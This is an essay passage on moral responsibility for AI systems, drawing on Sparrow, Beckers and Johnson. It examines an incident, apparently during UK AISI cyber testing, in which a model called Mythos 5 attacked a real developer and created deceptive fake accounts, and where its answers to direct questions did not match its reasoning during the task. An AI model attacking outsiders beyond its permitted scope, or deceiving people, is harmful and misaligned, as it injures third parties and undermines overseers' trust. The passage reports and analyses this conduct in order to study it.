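In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow sharpened Andreas Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap. He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, because neither chose the act. He also argued that blaming the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

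Replay weakens Matthias's premise that the makers of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour. Nobody could have foreseen that Mythos 5 would pick that developer, but its tendency to attack outsiders was measurable. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. It has since added one, and in a simulated version Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Part of the responsibility gap therefore came from incomplete testing, for which people can be held responsible. Anyone who now runs the same model in the same way has little reason to be surprised by similar harm.

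In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Sander Beckers defines conditions for moral responsibility that could apply to an AI system as well as a person. The action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have been aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences. He states both conditions in terms of causal models, as Halpern does.

The second condition is hard to apply to Mythos 5. When asked, and given enough clarifications, it answered that the attack would harm a real person, which looks like awareness. While attacking, it often wrote that the person was simulated or didn't consider harm at all. In a human, this mismatch would raise suspicion of self-deception or lying, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may simply work well for direct questions and badly in long tasks. Anthropic also examined the model's internals for hidden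 doubts and found weak signs of them, which it considers inconclusive. A definition of blame based on what the agent believed has to specify whether its answers, its writing during the task or these internal signs count as the belief.

Other writers think that only people can answer for what a machine does. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, because any purposes they have come from the people who design and use them. Nguyen and colleagues argued something similar in the dispute over "rogue" agents at OpenAI. The practical case for this view is strong, because people who blame someone normally demand an explanation, an apology or some repair, and a model's apology commits nobody to anything. The model can't make the repairs either, since only Anthropic can retrain Mythos 5 and only AISI can close its network.

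Yet Anthropic uses moral words for its own models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct of Mythos 5 "a severe form of dishonesty", and the September assessment described the model's judgment as "negligent". This language does more to implicate Anthropic's staff than to protect them, because Anthropic trained the model. "Operational failures" had pointed to the set-up of the tests, which a partner had built, while "recklessness" points to training, which is Anthropic's job.

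Negligence means falling below a standard of care, and a reviewer can establish it from conduct alone. In this case, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real before it attacked someone on it. Dishonesty also depends on what the agent believed. A player who bluffs at cards isn't dishonest, and neither is an agent that deceives what it sincerely takes to be a character in an exercise. Whether the fake accounts were dishonest therefore depends on whether Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was fake, which the investigators could not settle. Until they can, "deceptive" is a safer word, since the accounts were built to mislead whoever read them. A review can use words like these to describe a pattern that needs fixing without deciding whether the model is a moral agent.
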